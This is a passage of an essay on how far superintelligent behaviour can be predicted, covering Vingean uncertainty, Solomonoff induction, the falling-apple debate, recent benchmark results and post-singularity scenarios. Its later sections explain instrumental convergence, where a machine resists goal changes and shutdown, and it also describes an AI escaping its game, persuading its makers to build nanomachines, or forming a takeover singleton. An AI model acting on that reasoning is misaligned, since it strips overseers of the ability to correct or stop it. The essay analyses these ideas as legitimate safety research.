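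The drive to the airport differs from chess because ignorance of the facts is enough to separate the forecast of the route from the forecast of the destination. An ideal reasoner with no map of the city could give left and right equal probability at every junction and still be 99% sure that the car would reach the airport. The two forecasts are consistent because, without a map, the reasoner doesn't know where a given list of turns leads. In chess, the rules fix the result of any sequence of moves, so only a limit on calculation can separate the two forecasts. Our uncertainty about a superintelligence would be of both kinds, because we don't know all the relevant facts and can't work out everything that follows from the ones we do know.

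In *Vingean Agency*, the AI researcher Abram Demski also argues that Vingean uncertainty depends on the observer as much as on the agent. He imagines that Bob believes Alice knows everything he knows and more. Bob can't work out her plans, so he can narrow down what she will do only by asking what would serve her goals. If Bob later becomes smarter than Alice, he can predict her actions directly and no longer needs to think about her goals. Still, Demski says that although he understands how ants find the food in his house, it usually takes less computation to think of them in terms of their goal of finding it.

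A commenter on Demski's post saw no difficulty in this. We can predict that a helium balloon will rise by comparing the densities of helium and air, and we still trust that prediction even though someone with enough computing power could track every molecule.

### What insects know about people

Hal Finney made a simpler version of the case for prediction ten years before Yudkowsky's essays. In a post that he repeated for Hanson's discussion of the singularity, Finney (1998) examined the popular analogy that posthumans will be to us as we are to insects. The analogy seems to imply that we will understand nothing about posthumans, because insects understand nothing about us. Finney pointed out that insects probably don't understand anything at all, in our sense of the word. To make the comparison fair, he asked what insects do instead of understanding.

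Finney's answer was that insects have a working model of the world built into their instincts. A butterfly finds flowers and flies away from large animals, including humans, and its model is correct about the humans who are trying to catch it. Fleas, lice, ants and cockroaches manage to live off people. None of these insects can predict a human conversation, but they get some of the things that matter to them right. Finney concluded that we might be able to predict some of what posthumans do, at the level we can understand, without coming close to following their thoughts.

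This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the analogy proves that we can know nothing, but it is less comforting about how well we would do. A butterfly's instincts evolved through countless encounters with large animals, in which the butterflies that reacted badly tended to die. People have had no such practice with superintelligence. Insects also do badly when humans try something new, as cockroaches did when their instincts had not prepared them for insecticide.

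### A proof that we can't predict the actions

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) that we cannot "precisely and consistently" predict which actions a superintelligence will take, even if we know its final goals. He offers a proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions.

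The proof applies only to someone who can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions, and some decisions are easy to predict. Any club player can tell that Deep Blue will usually recapture if its queen is taken. Yampolskiy allows for this and says that forecasts can still be better than random. The proof also has a gap because, like Vinge's Principle, it works only for people who have to predict without help. If a superintelligence truthfully announced each decision a minute in advance, anyone could predict its decisions without becoming smarter.

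Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky disagree less than the paper's title suggests. Yampolskiy accepts that the people who built Deep Blue and AlphaZero could predict that their programs would play to win, though they couldn't predict each move. He also quotes Yudkowsky's view that unpredictable intelligence is not like random noise. But he suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the amount of surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. RandomBlue makes this doubtful, because its moves are as hard to predict as Deep Blue's even though it has no intelligence.

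More importantly, he argues that people would find most ways of reaching any goal undesirable or unsafe. In chess the route hardly matters, because a win counts the same however many pieces the winner loses. But you would care a great deal if your friend drove through a crowd to get you to the airport. Predicting that a smarter mind will reach its goal therefore doesn't tell you whether you will survive the way it gets there.

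We can know something about all of a system's actions without knowing what they will be, so unpredictability alone doesn't support Yampolskiy's conclusion that completely safe AI will always be impossible. A chess program that can only choose from a list of legal moves will never make an illegal one, however brilliant or surprising its play. Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, which implies that no single method can tell for every program whether it will behave in a given way. But people can still prove things about a particular program, especially one they designed with the proof in mind. It would be far harder to prove something useful about a system that acts in the real world, because nobody has a list of safe actions for it to choose from.

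Machines would face this problem too. In Good's loop, each machine designs a smarter one, and Vinge's Principle implies that it must approve the design without knowing exactly what its successor will do. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who suggest that a designer might predict the consequences by inspecting the design, or choose among consequences by choosing among designs. If that proved difficult, a machine with fixed goals would have a reason not to rush to build its successor, a possibility that few of the growth models allow for.

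### When nobody knows the goal

All these examples depend on knowing what the agent is trying to do. Yudkowsky acknowledges that he can predict the result of Kasparov's game because he knows what counts as success for Kasparov. If you don't know where your friend is driving, you can infer from his skill as a driver only that he will probably reach his destination.

We can't predict what a superintelligence will do just by assuming it will act rationally. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, describes an agent that picks the action with the highest average payoff, weighted by probability. Demski points out that the theory alone makes no empirical predictions. A chess player who loses every game may be trying to lose and playing perfectly for that goal. Almost any behaviour is rational for some goal, so we can't rule anything out until we know something about the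 goal.

Even partial knowledge of an agent's goal would help us predict the outcome. Suppose the agent has one of ten equally likely goals, each leading to a different future, and we are 90% sure that it will achieve its goal. Each of those futures then has a probability of only about 9%, but there is a 90% chance that one of the ten will happen. That would be a strong prediction if there were thousands of other possible futures.

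Bostrom took roughly this approach in his 1998 reply to Vinge, which Yampolskiy quotes at length. He argued that people will create the first superintelligence, or become it, so they should be able to influence what it values. We could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time and ask what the world would look like if each were carried as far as possible. This assumes that the system's builders can give it the values they intend, and that those values are specific enough to predict anything. Yampolskiy gives "make the world better" as an example of a goal that may be too abstract. People with opposite plans could all accept it.

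We can also work backwards from what an agent does. If Alice wants cheese and turns left, Demski says, there is probably cheese on the left. If we found an alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables, we could infer that its makers wanted to move fluids and electricity efficiently, even if we didn't know what the electricity was for. This works because the same means are useful for many different goals, a thesis known as instrumental convergence. But we can make this kind of inference only after the machine has been built.

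### When the rules are open

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if we can't hold all its options in our minds. To a beginner, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board but not in the world, because the beginner knows it won't reach out and knock the board over. Yudkowsky warns that games confine players less than they seem to. A perfect noughts-and-crosses player can't beat a careful human by playing well, but it might win if it found a way onto the internet and paid a bystander to punch its opponent.

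Uncontainability is stronger when the agent uses facts we don't know. Yudkowsky imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the eleventh century. They might understand a plan to cool a house with river water, but they wouldn't recognize the sketch as a solution, because it relies on physics that nobody had discovered yet.

Yudkowsky's reply to the event-horizon claim partly holds in this example. If you told this person that the machine's makers wanted a cooler house and were very good at getting what they wanted, he could correctly predict that the house would get cooler without understanding any of the components. But he couldn't tell how cool it could get, or whether the same people could also turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals or fly to the moon. We know that a win is possible in chess, but we often don't know which real-world goals even a perfect agent could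 achieve.

Known science sets some limits on what a smarter mind can do. Yampolskiy quotes 1998 comments by the physicist Michael Nielsen, who thought it ridiculous to say that we can't make useful predictions about a world with dominant AI, since we can at least use the laws of physics to exclude some possibilities. Yampolskiy also quotes Arbital's example that we understand chemistry well enough to say that no mind, however clever, will make gold from lead with non-radioactive reagents. Arbital adds that seeing no sign of aliens is weak evidence against faster-than-light travel, which would make their absence harder to explain.

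But Arbital also asks why we should be the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. People in the tenth century couldn't have anticipated what people with the same kind of brain would do in the twentieth. The strength of this objection depends on the subject. Experiments have tested the chemistry of lead thoroughly, so surprises are unlikely. We understand human psychology much less well, and Arbital notes that people have already found many surprising ways to exploit it. We should therefore be more confident in predicting what a superintelligence could do to metals than what it could persuade us to do.

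### When there is no steady goal

Kasparov wants to win from the first move to the last, but a superhuman AI system might not pursue any goal so consistently. *Investigating the Role of Agency in AI X-Risk* reviews a model by Eric Drexler in which superintelligence consists of many systems, each built for a particular task, rather than one general agent. But AI Impacts' *Agency* suggests that anything with preferences probably has a reason to make its choices more coherent, and so to become more goal-directed. Even if that is right, we couldn't infer from it how long the process would take or which preferences the system would end up with.

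If Drexler's picture is right, we could still predict what each system would do at its own task. A system for designing drugs would probably produce good drugs. But the combined effect of thousands of such systems might not be anyone's goal, so knowing each system's goal would not be enough to predict it. In the 1998 discussion where Finney posted his argument about insects, Damien Sullivan suggested that companies are already superhuman in this sense, since supposedly no one fully understands a Boeing 747. We know a good deal about companies' goals, but that doesn't let us predict the economy in detail.

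Competition causes a similar problem. We can predict that Deep Blue will beat a beginner, but not who will win if it plays an equally strong program. Several superintelligences with conflicting goals might block one another, and we could then infer little about the result from each one's strength. Bostrom thought that economic reasoning could still predict some of their behaviour, though such predictions would cover matters like trade and prices, not whose plans succeed.

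### What is left of the event horizon

The drive to the airport shows that we can sometimes predict the result of an agent's actions without predicting the actions themselves. Vinge's 1995 claim that the future beyond a superintelligence is "completely unknowable" assumes that we can't, so Yudkowsky's reply defeats it. The reply also removes the reason for the fatalism that Bostrom objected to in 1998. If the result depends on the agent's goals, and its designers can influence those goals, then it matters which system they build.

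Vinge's milder claim, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable", still holds. The air conditioner is a good example, since someone can predict that it will cool the room without having any idea how it works. Despite the horizon, Vinge told the 1998 discussion that he liked to speculate about the world after a singularity, though he usually admitted first that he had no business doing so.

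John Campbell's advice to novelists also holds, though mainly for strong superhumanity. *Vinge's Law* reports an observation by the science-fiction writer Larry Niven that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. A patient author can therefore portray a mind that is only faster than ours, but cannot do the same for a mind that is better in kind. The same is true of forecasting. Given enough time, people could work out what a merely faster mind would do, though probably long after it had acted.

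The reply leaves forecasters with a conditional prediction that a superintelligence will probably achieve a goal if it pursues the goal steadily, the goal is physically possible, and no equal opposes it. Chess players know these conditions hold when Deep Blue plays a beginner, but nobody knows yet whether they would hold for a superintelligence. The prediction is therefore only as useful as the evidence about a superintelligence's goals, abilities and rivals.

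## How much could an ideal reasoner learn from little evidence?

Yudkowsky uses Bayes' theorem to estimate how well any mind, including a superintelligence, could learn from evidence. An ideal Bayesian reasoner draws every conclusion its evidence supports, so no real mind with the same prior could learn more from the same data. If human scientists fall far short of that ideal, a machine has a lot of room to do better.

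### The flickering stars

Yudkowsky makes this case in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is as able as Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, one every second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. People record the changes as a string of binary digits. Within about five hours they notice that the string nearly repeats itself every 16,384 digits and that neighbouring groups of 32 digits are similar, so it looks like a grid 512 groups wide. The changes stop after seven weeks and 4,194,304 digits.

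After ten years of work on this single grid, scientists are left with two theories. In one, the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and in the other it is a cellular automaton, a set of cells that change according to simple rules. To avoid fooling themselves, the scientists show bright students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224. When a second grid arrives, its first 128 digits are enough to rule out the leading automaton theories. The third grid shows how the objects accelerate, which forces a major revision, but the fifth looks almost exactly as people expected.

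The grids are frames of a video, and humanity is living in a computer simulation that belongs to slow and not very intelligent aliens. People eventually work out the aliens' psychology, talk their way onto the alien internet and persuade someone there to mix the vials that produce the first nanomachines. This takes half a billion years in human time, which is three days for the aliens. The humans stand for an AI and the aliens for us.

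In his most famous claim about learning, Yudkowsky writes that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame. General relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory, explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. Yudkowsky adds that the superintelligence might still favour Newton's theory at that stage. Three frames are the fewest that could show acceleration, because one gives the apple's position, two give its speed and a third shows the speed changing.

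### Thirty bits for a billion hypotheses

A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Suppose there are a billion equally likely hypotheses, exactly one of them is true, and each answer rules out half of those that remain. After n answers, 1,000,000,000 / 2ⁿ are left. Since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, thirty bits are enough to find the true one. A trillion hypotheses, a thousand times as many, would require forty bits, only ten more.

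On average, a yes-or-no question can rule out at most half of the hypotheses. If there are a billion equally likely hypotheses and you ask "Is it hypothesis number seven?", a yes would identify the right one, but the chance of that is one in a billion, and a no rules out only one hypothesis.

A reader in the comments on *That Alien Message* asked how much more data a less efficient reasoner would need. The reply compares a reasoner that eliminates half of the hypotheses each day with one that eliminates a quarter. To narrow a billion hypotheses to one, the first needs 30 days and the second about 72. The reply gives 20 and 49, which are roughly the figures for a million. The ratio is about 2.4 however many hypotheses there are. A superintelligence could need millions of times less data than people do only if people were wasting nearly all of theirs.

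Yudkowsky argues that the limit on what a reasoner can learn from evidence need not be close to what humans achieve. An uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contains more than seven million bits. Most of those bits don't answer well-chosen questions, and he accepts that repeated information doesn't count twice and that a bit can't inform anyone about something unrelated to it. But he thinks a limit can still be very high, and gives the example of a supernova, whose power output is limited but far too great for a flame-retardant suit to protect you.

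### Solomonoff's prior

The calculation started with a list of equally likely hypotheses, and a real reasoner has no such list. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed using every possible computer program as a hypothesis and giving shorter programs more weight. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves it. The probability of the data x is then

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over every program p whose output begins with x

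To predict the next digit, the reasoner compares M for the data followed by 0 with M for the data followed by 1. A very short program can print "01" five hundred times, but a program that prints the results of a thousand coin flips usually has to be about as long as the list of results. Solomonoff's prior therefore favours regular patterns, which makes it a mathematical version of Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations.

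If some program of ℓ bits generates the data, its weight is one of the terms in the sum, so M(x) can never fall below 2^(−ℓ), however long the data become. The reasoner's total surprise, measured as −log₂ M(x), therefore can't exceed ℓ bits. It goes up by one bit each time something happens that the reasoner thought had a 50% chance. If a one-kilobyte program generated an endless video, the reasoner's surprise would total at most 8,000 bits. But a program that outputs a video of an apple has to specify the camera, the light and the apple as well as the laws of physics, so it would be much longer than the laws alone.

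No computer can calculate M(x) exactly, because it would have to determine which programs eventually print x. Some programs run for a very long time before they print anything, and others run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop, and the same obstacle applies here. A computer could run more and more programs and add up the weights of those that have printed x so far. The total would approach M(x) from below, but the computer could never determine how much was missing.

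Even a simplified version of the ideal reasoner would be impractical to run by brute force. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 bits, which is about the length of a twelve-letter word. A machine that tested a billion billion strings every second would need 40,000 years to test them all.

The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Translating from one language to another adds a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters with enough data but could matter a great deal with only three frames. General relativity would be a shorter program in a language with a built-in command for curved space, so the theory's standing after three frames would depend partly on which language was chosen before seeing any of them.

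### What the apple can't show

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, examined the claim in a 2023 essay and thinks it is wrong or at least misleading. titotal accepts that the first few images would rule out an enormous range of possible worlds. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, for example, marks near its centre move further than marks at its edge, and some vanish on one side while others appear on the other. A clever reasoner could infer a solid object in three dimensions. But the returns diminish fast. Once the reasoner knows that the apple is accelerating steadily, frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

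The webcam also can't measure the gravitational attraction between apples. In Newton's theory all masses attract one another, but two apples dropped side by side fall in parallel, which looks like evidence against it. The attraction between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is about 2.7 trillionths of a newton, which would move each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure for the distance is ten times smaller because of an error in the acceleration.) titotal's estimate of the force of a gentle breeze on an apple is several billion times larger than this attraction. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between two balls in the 1790s, but he needed an experiment designed for it, with a heavy lead ball, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

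The reasoner also could not see how gravity changes with distance. Over a fall of one metre, the Earth's pull increases by about three parts in ten million, so the video would look the same under an inverse-square law, an inverse-cube law or a constant force. The differences between Newton's and Einstein's theories are also far too small for a webcam to detect. Astronomers found them in a drift of Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, and in starlight that the Sun bends by about half a thousandth of a degree.

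Theories simpler than Newton's fit the video frames just as well. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. All these theories predict the same pixels, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, however smart the reasoner is.

titotal's essay includes a picture of an apple and another of some grass, and invites readers to think about how a superintelligence might use them. Both turn out to be computer graphics, made with code that contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A reasoner that confidently deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about where they came from.

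### What can be said for Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky only claimed that the reasoner would be considering general relativity. titotal replies that a monkey at a typewriter could write down the equations too, and that an invented theory is useful only if the evidence supports it. Before it sees the first frame, Solomonoff's reasoner is already considering every theory that a computer can simulate, so Yudkowsky's claim is trivially true of it. The claim would be interesting only if it meant that the reasoner gave general relativity a probability high enough to act on.

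A better defence is that Solomonoff's prior measures simplicity by the length of a program and ignores how long it takes to run. titotal argues that general relativity takes far more work to simulate than Newton's law, but that doesn't make it less simple by this measure. Einstein's equations fit on one line for anyone who already knows the geometry. A mind that knew the mathematics of curved spaces as well as we know arithmetic might find the two theories about equally simple. But "things fall at a constant acceleration" would still be simpler than either.

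The accelerating spaceship actually supports Yudkowsky's argument. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) recounts that Einstein began with much the same idea in 1907, when he realized that acceleration mimics gravity. At the time, the only known failure of Newton's theory was Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. So a good enough thinker can reach the right theory before the data require it.

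Einstein had much more to work with than a falling apple when he developed general relativity. He knew the equations of electromagnetism, the failed attempts to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, and experiments showing to one part in a billion that all bodies fall at the same rate. A commenter on *That Alien Message* adds that Einstein had been taking in rich sensory data since birth. He lacked speed and reliability, however. In 1913 he and Marcel Grossmann came very close to the final equations but rejected them by mistake, which delayed the theory by two years. A superintelligence might well have avoided that delay without any new observations.

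LessWrong readers once tried a small version of the story. *Contest: An Alien Message* gave them an unexplained binary file and two weeks to find the rule behind it. *Alien Message Contest Solution* reports that they found it in two days. One reader complained that the file was too easy because it consisted of numbers in a standard computer format. Knowing that format helped the readers a lot, and an alien would not have known it. Learning that seems to require very little data often relies on a great deal of earlier data.

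### Information, computation and time

Yudkowsky's story is mostly about how much information the data contain, and titotal's strongest objections are about the same thing. Even an ideal reasoner can't extract the attraction between two apples from a video that doesn't record it.

Limited computing power is a separate obstacle. Even if the data are enough to identify one theory, finding it could take longer than the age of the universe. A real machine can test only a few theories, so its success depends on how well it chooses them. The story avoids this problem by giving a planet of geniuses ten years to study each frame.

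Experiments also take time. Mercury would still take 88 days to orbit the Sun if the astronomer thought a million times faster than we do. Einstein finished his general theory of relativity in November 1915, but astronomers had to wait for a solar eclipse in 1919 to confirm that the Sun bends starlight as he predicted.

A better reasoner would need fewer experiments because it would choose ones that rule out more hypotheses. Suppose it had a billion hypotheses, and each yes-or-no experiment took a year and ruled out half of those remaining. It would need thirty experiments. These would take thirty years if it had to see each result before designing the next experiment, but only one year if it could design them all in advance and had enough equipment to run them at once. Both plans use the same thirty bits of information, so the number of bits doesn't determine how long the work would take.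 The dispute over whether AI companies have enough chips to test their machines' ideas is about this limit on equipment.

titotal thinks an AI could have worked out the laws of physics much faster than people did, but only with the results of the same kinds of experiment. The story is consistent with that. Its humans learn a great deal by reading the aliens' physics papers, and they can't build anything until an alien mixes the vials for them. A real AI would start with the published results of centuries of human experiments, as titotal acknowledges, so it would be far better off than the mind at the webcam.

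### How much data current systems need

Current AI systems acquire their general knowledge from enormous amounts of data. *Introducing talkie* describes a fairly small language model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. A person reading eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would need about 4,500 years to read that much, so even Einstein must have learned from far less text.

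More data don't necessarily lead a system to the underlying law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, on the paths of planets. The largest training sets in that work contained 20 billion tokens, according to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026). The transformer predicted the orbits very accurately. They then trained it further on a small set of examples of the force on a planet, to test whether it would generalize from them according to Newton's law, but the forces it predicted followed a nonsensical law. The network had learned only to fit the curves, which was enough to predict the next position. Solomonoff's reasoner, given the same orbits, would have favoured a short law that explained them all.

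Large models that already know a great deal can learn some new things very quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple computer games with no stated rules or goal, so players must learn what each action does by trying it. Systems are scored on how many actions they take compared with people seeing the game for the first time. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score on the semi-private games rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software that connects a model to the games) and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

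Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, treats the gap between the model's scores in two harnesses as a reason for doubt. The standard harness kept only the notes the model chose to write, while the other also preserved its reasoning between requests. People also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the higher score seems a fair measure of the whole system. ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, however, so the exact figures call for some caution. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that by December a newer version of the model had reached 100% with the harness that preserved reasoning.

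These results support Yudkowsky's general point that better thinking can replace data. With the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. The maximum setting also cost less overall, about $26,000 compared with $48,000, because the model did more reasoning per move and needed fewer moves.

Zeng and colleagues got a similar effect from older models with a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. The harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from about 13% to 95% without any change to the model. The comparison slightly overstates the gain, because the researchers reran low-scoring games and kept the better result. The method resembles a crude, practical version of Solomonoff's, since it looks for programs that reproduce the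 data, but it relies on what the model has already learned to suggest a few good ones.

AI systems have found scientific laws harder to learn than games. ARIA, a British agency that funds research, built five virtual worlds, each with about five rules unlike those on Earth, and gave AI systems simulated instruments and up to 24 hours to work out the rules. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world. In physics, ecology and genetics, neither GPT-5.5 nor Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three. These are each model's best results from three attempts, and wrong rules were not penalized. However, the models are already out of date, and ARIA saw large gains over the previous six months.

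Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, goes too far in arguing that language models are "structurally incapable" of Einstein's leap from experience to new axioms. Systems that work out the hidden rules of an unfamiliar game or an invented chemistry propose and test explanations, at least on a small scale. But unlike the world Einstein studied, those worlds were designed by people to have only a few rules, and the systems could run experiments in them quickly and easily.

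Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, propose a fairer trial, in which an expert committee would choose a historical breakthrough, give an AI system everything people knew beforehand but nothing discovered later, and see whether it could make the same discovery. Developers can train a model on old text alone, as they did with talkie, but talkie's text runs to 1930, fifteen years after general relativity. A system that derived the theory from what physicists knew in 1907 would be much better evidence for Yudkowsky's claim than any argument about apples.

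### What the upper bound leaves open

Solomonoff's reasoner shows that probability theory allows a machine to learn far more than people do from the same observations. This answers the claim that human scientists must already be close to the limit. But the ideal is only an upper limit, so it gives no reason to think that a particular machine will come close to it.

The ideal is even less useful for predicting how fast the world would change after a singularity, because it leaves out the time needed to think and collect evidence. A doctor who wants to know whether a drug prevents disease over ten years has to wait ten years or find a quicker measurement that predicts the result. A superintelligence would probably be very good at finding such measurements, but it would need evidence that they work.

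## What would a world after the singularity be like?

Probability theory limits how much a superintelligence could learn from its evidence, but not what it would want or how it would live. Writers who describe the world after a singularity usually reason from one premise about the new minds, such as that they could copy themselves or that they would need resources for almost any goal, and their conclusions differ widely.

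### Minds that copy and merge

Vinge thought the new minds would be strange mainly because of how they communicate. Speech and writing carry very little information compared with what goes on inside a brain, and machines on a fast network would not have this limit. In 1993 he predicted that strongly superhuman minds would sometimes communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech, and could copy parts of themselves and merge with one another. A mind might grow to work on a hard problem and shrink again afterwards.

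He believed this world would be too different for our ideas of good and evil to apply, because they assume "isolated, immutable minds". If two people could merge for an afternoon and then separate, each remembering everything both had done, it would be hard to say who should keep a promise one of them had made that morning. Immortality would raise a similar problem. A mind that never grew would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, and one that kept growing might have little in common with the person it used to be.

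Vinge could picture this world as a nightmare or a paradise. He expected there would still be work for minds of roughly human ability, perhaps as components of larger minds, and that some of these minds would have a one-sided dedication we would consider insane. In a more hopeful essay from 1996, which he attached to his replies in the 1998 discussion, he compared the new minds to bacteria and companies. Bacteria swap genes across species, so a useful trait can survive even if the strain that evolved it is outcompeted. When companies fail, their staff and knowledge usually move elsewhere. He imagined billions of connected minds competing in this way, with the losers still taking part.

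*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), starts from much the same premise, that software can pause, move to a better computer and copy itself perfectly, memories included. Identical copies can also pool what they learn. The report sketches several societies that such minds might form, including a shifting market of specialists and a huge collective of near-identical copies that cooperate as closely as the Borg in *Star Trek*.

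A third comes from the AI theorist Marcus Hutter (2012), who in *Can Intelligence Explode?* imagines minds that live in a virtual world and deal with the physical one mainly to get more computers. He argues that if everything in the virtual world sped up together, its inhabitants would experience progress at a normal pace, and people outside would soon be unable to recognise what was happening as an intelligence explosion.

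The premise that digital minds could be copied and paused is unusually safe, because people already do both with software every day. But minds with the same abilities could form a hive, a market or a virtual world, and the premise is little help in predicting which. That depends on what the minds want and how many of them hold power.

### What almost any mind would want

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligence could therefore care about nothing except calculating the digits of pi. Even with such a wide range of possible goals, Bostrom thinks there are at least three grounds for predicting a superintelligence's behaviour.

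The first is design, which he had already proposed in his 1998 reply to Vinge. If programmers can give a system a stable goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. The second is inheritance. A system that began as a detailed copy of a human brain might keep that person's motives, although the copying or later improvements could corrupt them.

Bostrom's third ground is instrumental convergence, which applies even if we know almost nothing about the system's final goal. He discusses five intermediate goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue, whatever their final goals: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Keeping the same final goals is the least obvious of these. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi can foresee that it would calculate fewer if someone changed that goal,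 so it has a reason to prevent the change.

For example, suppose a machine can let its operators switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the one it wants most, there is a 90% chance that it will prefer to stay on, even if it doesn't fear death or value its own life.

Bostrom credits the idea to the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that all advanced AI systems are likely to have certain "basic drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests an urge. Most people, for example, feel no drive to file their tax returns, but they do it because not filing would get in the way of other things they want. Omohundro's claim is also broader, since it covers every advanced system by default,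 while Bostrom's covers a wide range of goals and situations and allows for exceptions.

Some of these exceptions are important. A program with many copies may have little reason to protect any one of them. An agent might change its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. Intelligence also isn't always worth the resources it uses. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain.

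Bostrom's boldest prediction is that a superintelligence with no serious rivals, if it could build spacecraft able to copy themselves, could gradually colonise much of the observable universe from one successful launch. Even a slight use for more matter and energy would therefore justify the launch. The result would be a sphere of machinery centred on the home planet and expanding at some fraction of the speed of light. It would stop growing only when the expansion of the universe had carried the remaining galaxies out of reach.

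A modest goal might not prevent this. Bostrom considers an agent that wants only 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use further resources to count them again and again, because each check makes it slightly more certain of success. The argument applies only to an agent that always tries to raise its chance of success, however small the gain. An agent that stopped once it was 99% sure would count the paperclips without using up the galaxy's resources. Bostrom also accepts that rivals would change the calculation in ways nobody fully understands.

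### One decision-maker or many

The expanding sphere assumes that one agent is in charge. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) had already introduced the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, which can prevent any threat to its position and control major features of its territory, such as taxes. A singleton could be a superintelligent machine, a dictatorship or a democratic world republic. It could also be a moral code, if everyone who followed the code favoured others who did. A singleton could contain many independent agents with different aims, as a democracy does.

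Bostrom thinks that intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. One of his reasons is the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, states and international organisations. This is weak evidence, because the largest powers have still been rivals after every step so far. His better reason is that whoever made a breakthrough in AI could use the lead to stop others from catching up.

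The size of that lead depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose one company is six months ahead of a rival that follows the same path. If AI ability doubles every six months, the leader is twice as capable as the rival. If it doubles every two weeks, the leader is 13 doublings ahead, or about 8,000 times as capable. Runaway growth would therefore make the case for a singleton much stronger.

Robin Hanson expects a more competitive world. In a 2008 blog debate with Hanson, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky argued that one AI could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson thought innovations would spread among many competing developers, as they usually do. In a comment on one of Yudkowsky's posts, someone who appears to be Hanson put the chance of a single hostile AI suddenly taking over at under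 1%, but added that even a 1% risk is serious.

If Hanson is right, forecasters should study economics and natural selection instead of the goals of one ruler. He told the 1998 discussion that people would probably begin to copy human minds into computers within a century. These copies, often called uploads, could reproduce without people's biological limits. Suppose an upload costs $3 an hour to run and earns $30. Anyone with a computer could profit by running another copy, so the supply of workers would keep growing until competition pushed the wage down to about $3. Hanson described a society of this kind in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. Its economy grows very fast, but most of its inhabitants earn barely enough to keep running.

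Selection might have worse effects in space. According to Bostrom, Hanson's 1998 model predicts that, without a singleton, competing colonists would "burn up our cosmic commons". Colonists who used all their resources to reach the next star would get there before those who used some to enjoy the star they had already reached. After enough stars, the descendants of the most single-minded colonists would occupy the frontier, even if nobody had wanted this.

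In the world Hanson describes, wages fall to the cost of running a copy only if property rights hold, many owners compete and nobody limits copying. He has been fairly cautious about the picture as a whole. In a magazine article on the economics of the singularity, he wrote that he expected a break in history more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He later explained on his blog that this was a bit too bold, and that in his last draft he had written only that a break just as dramatic "may" come.

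### Where people fit in

People are either poor or irrelevant in most of these worlds. Kurzweil instead expects people to merge with their machines. He thinks they will adopt each improvement as it arrives, so there will never be a separate group of machines to overtake them.

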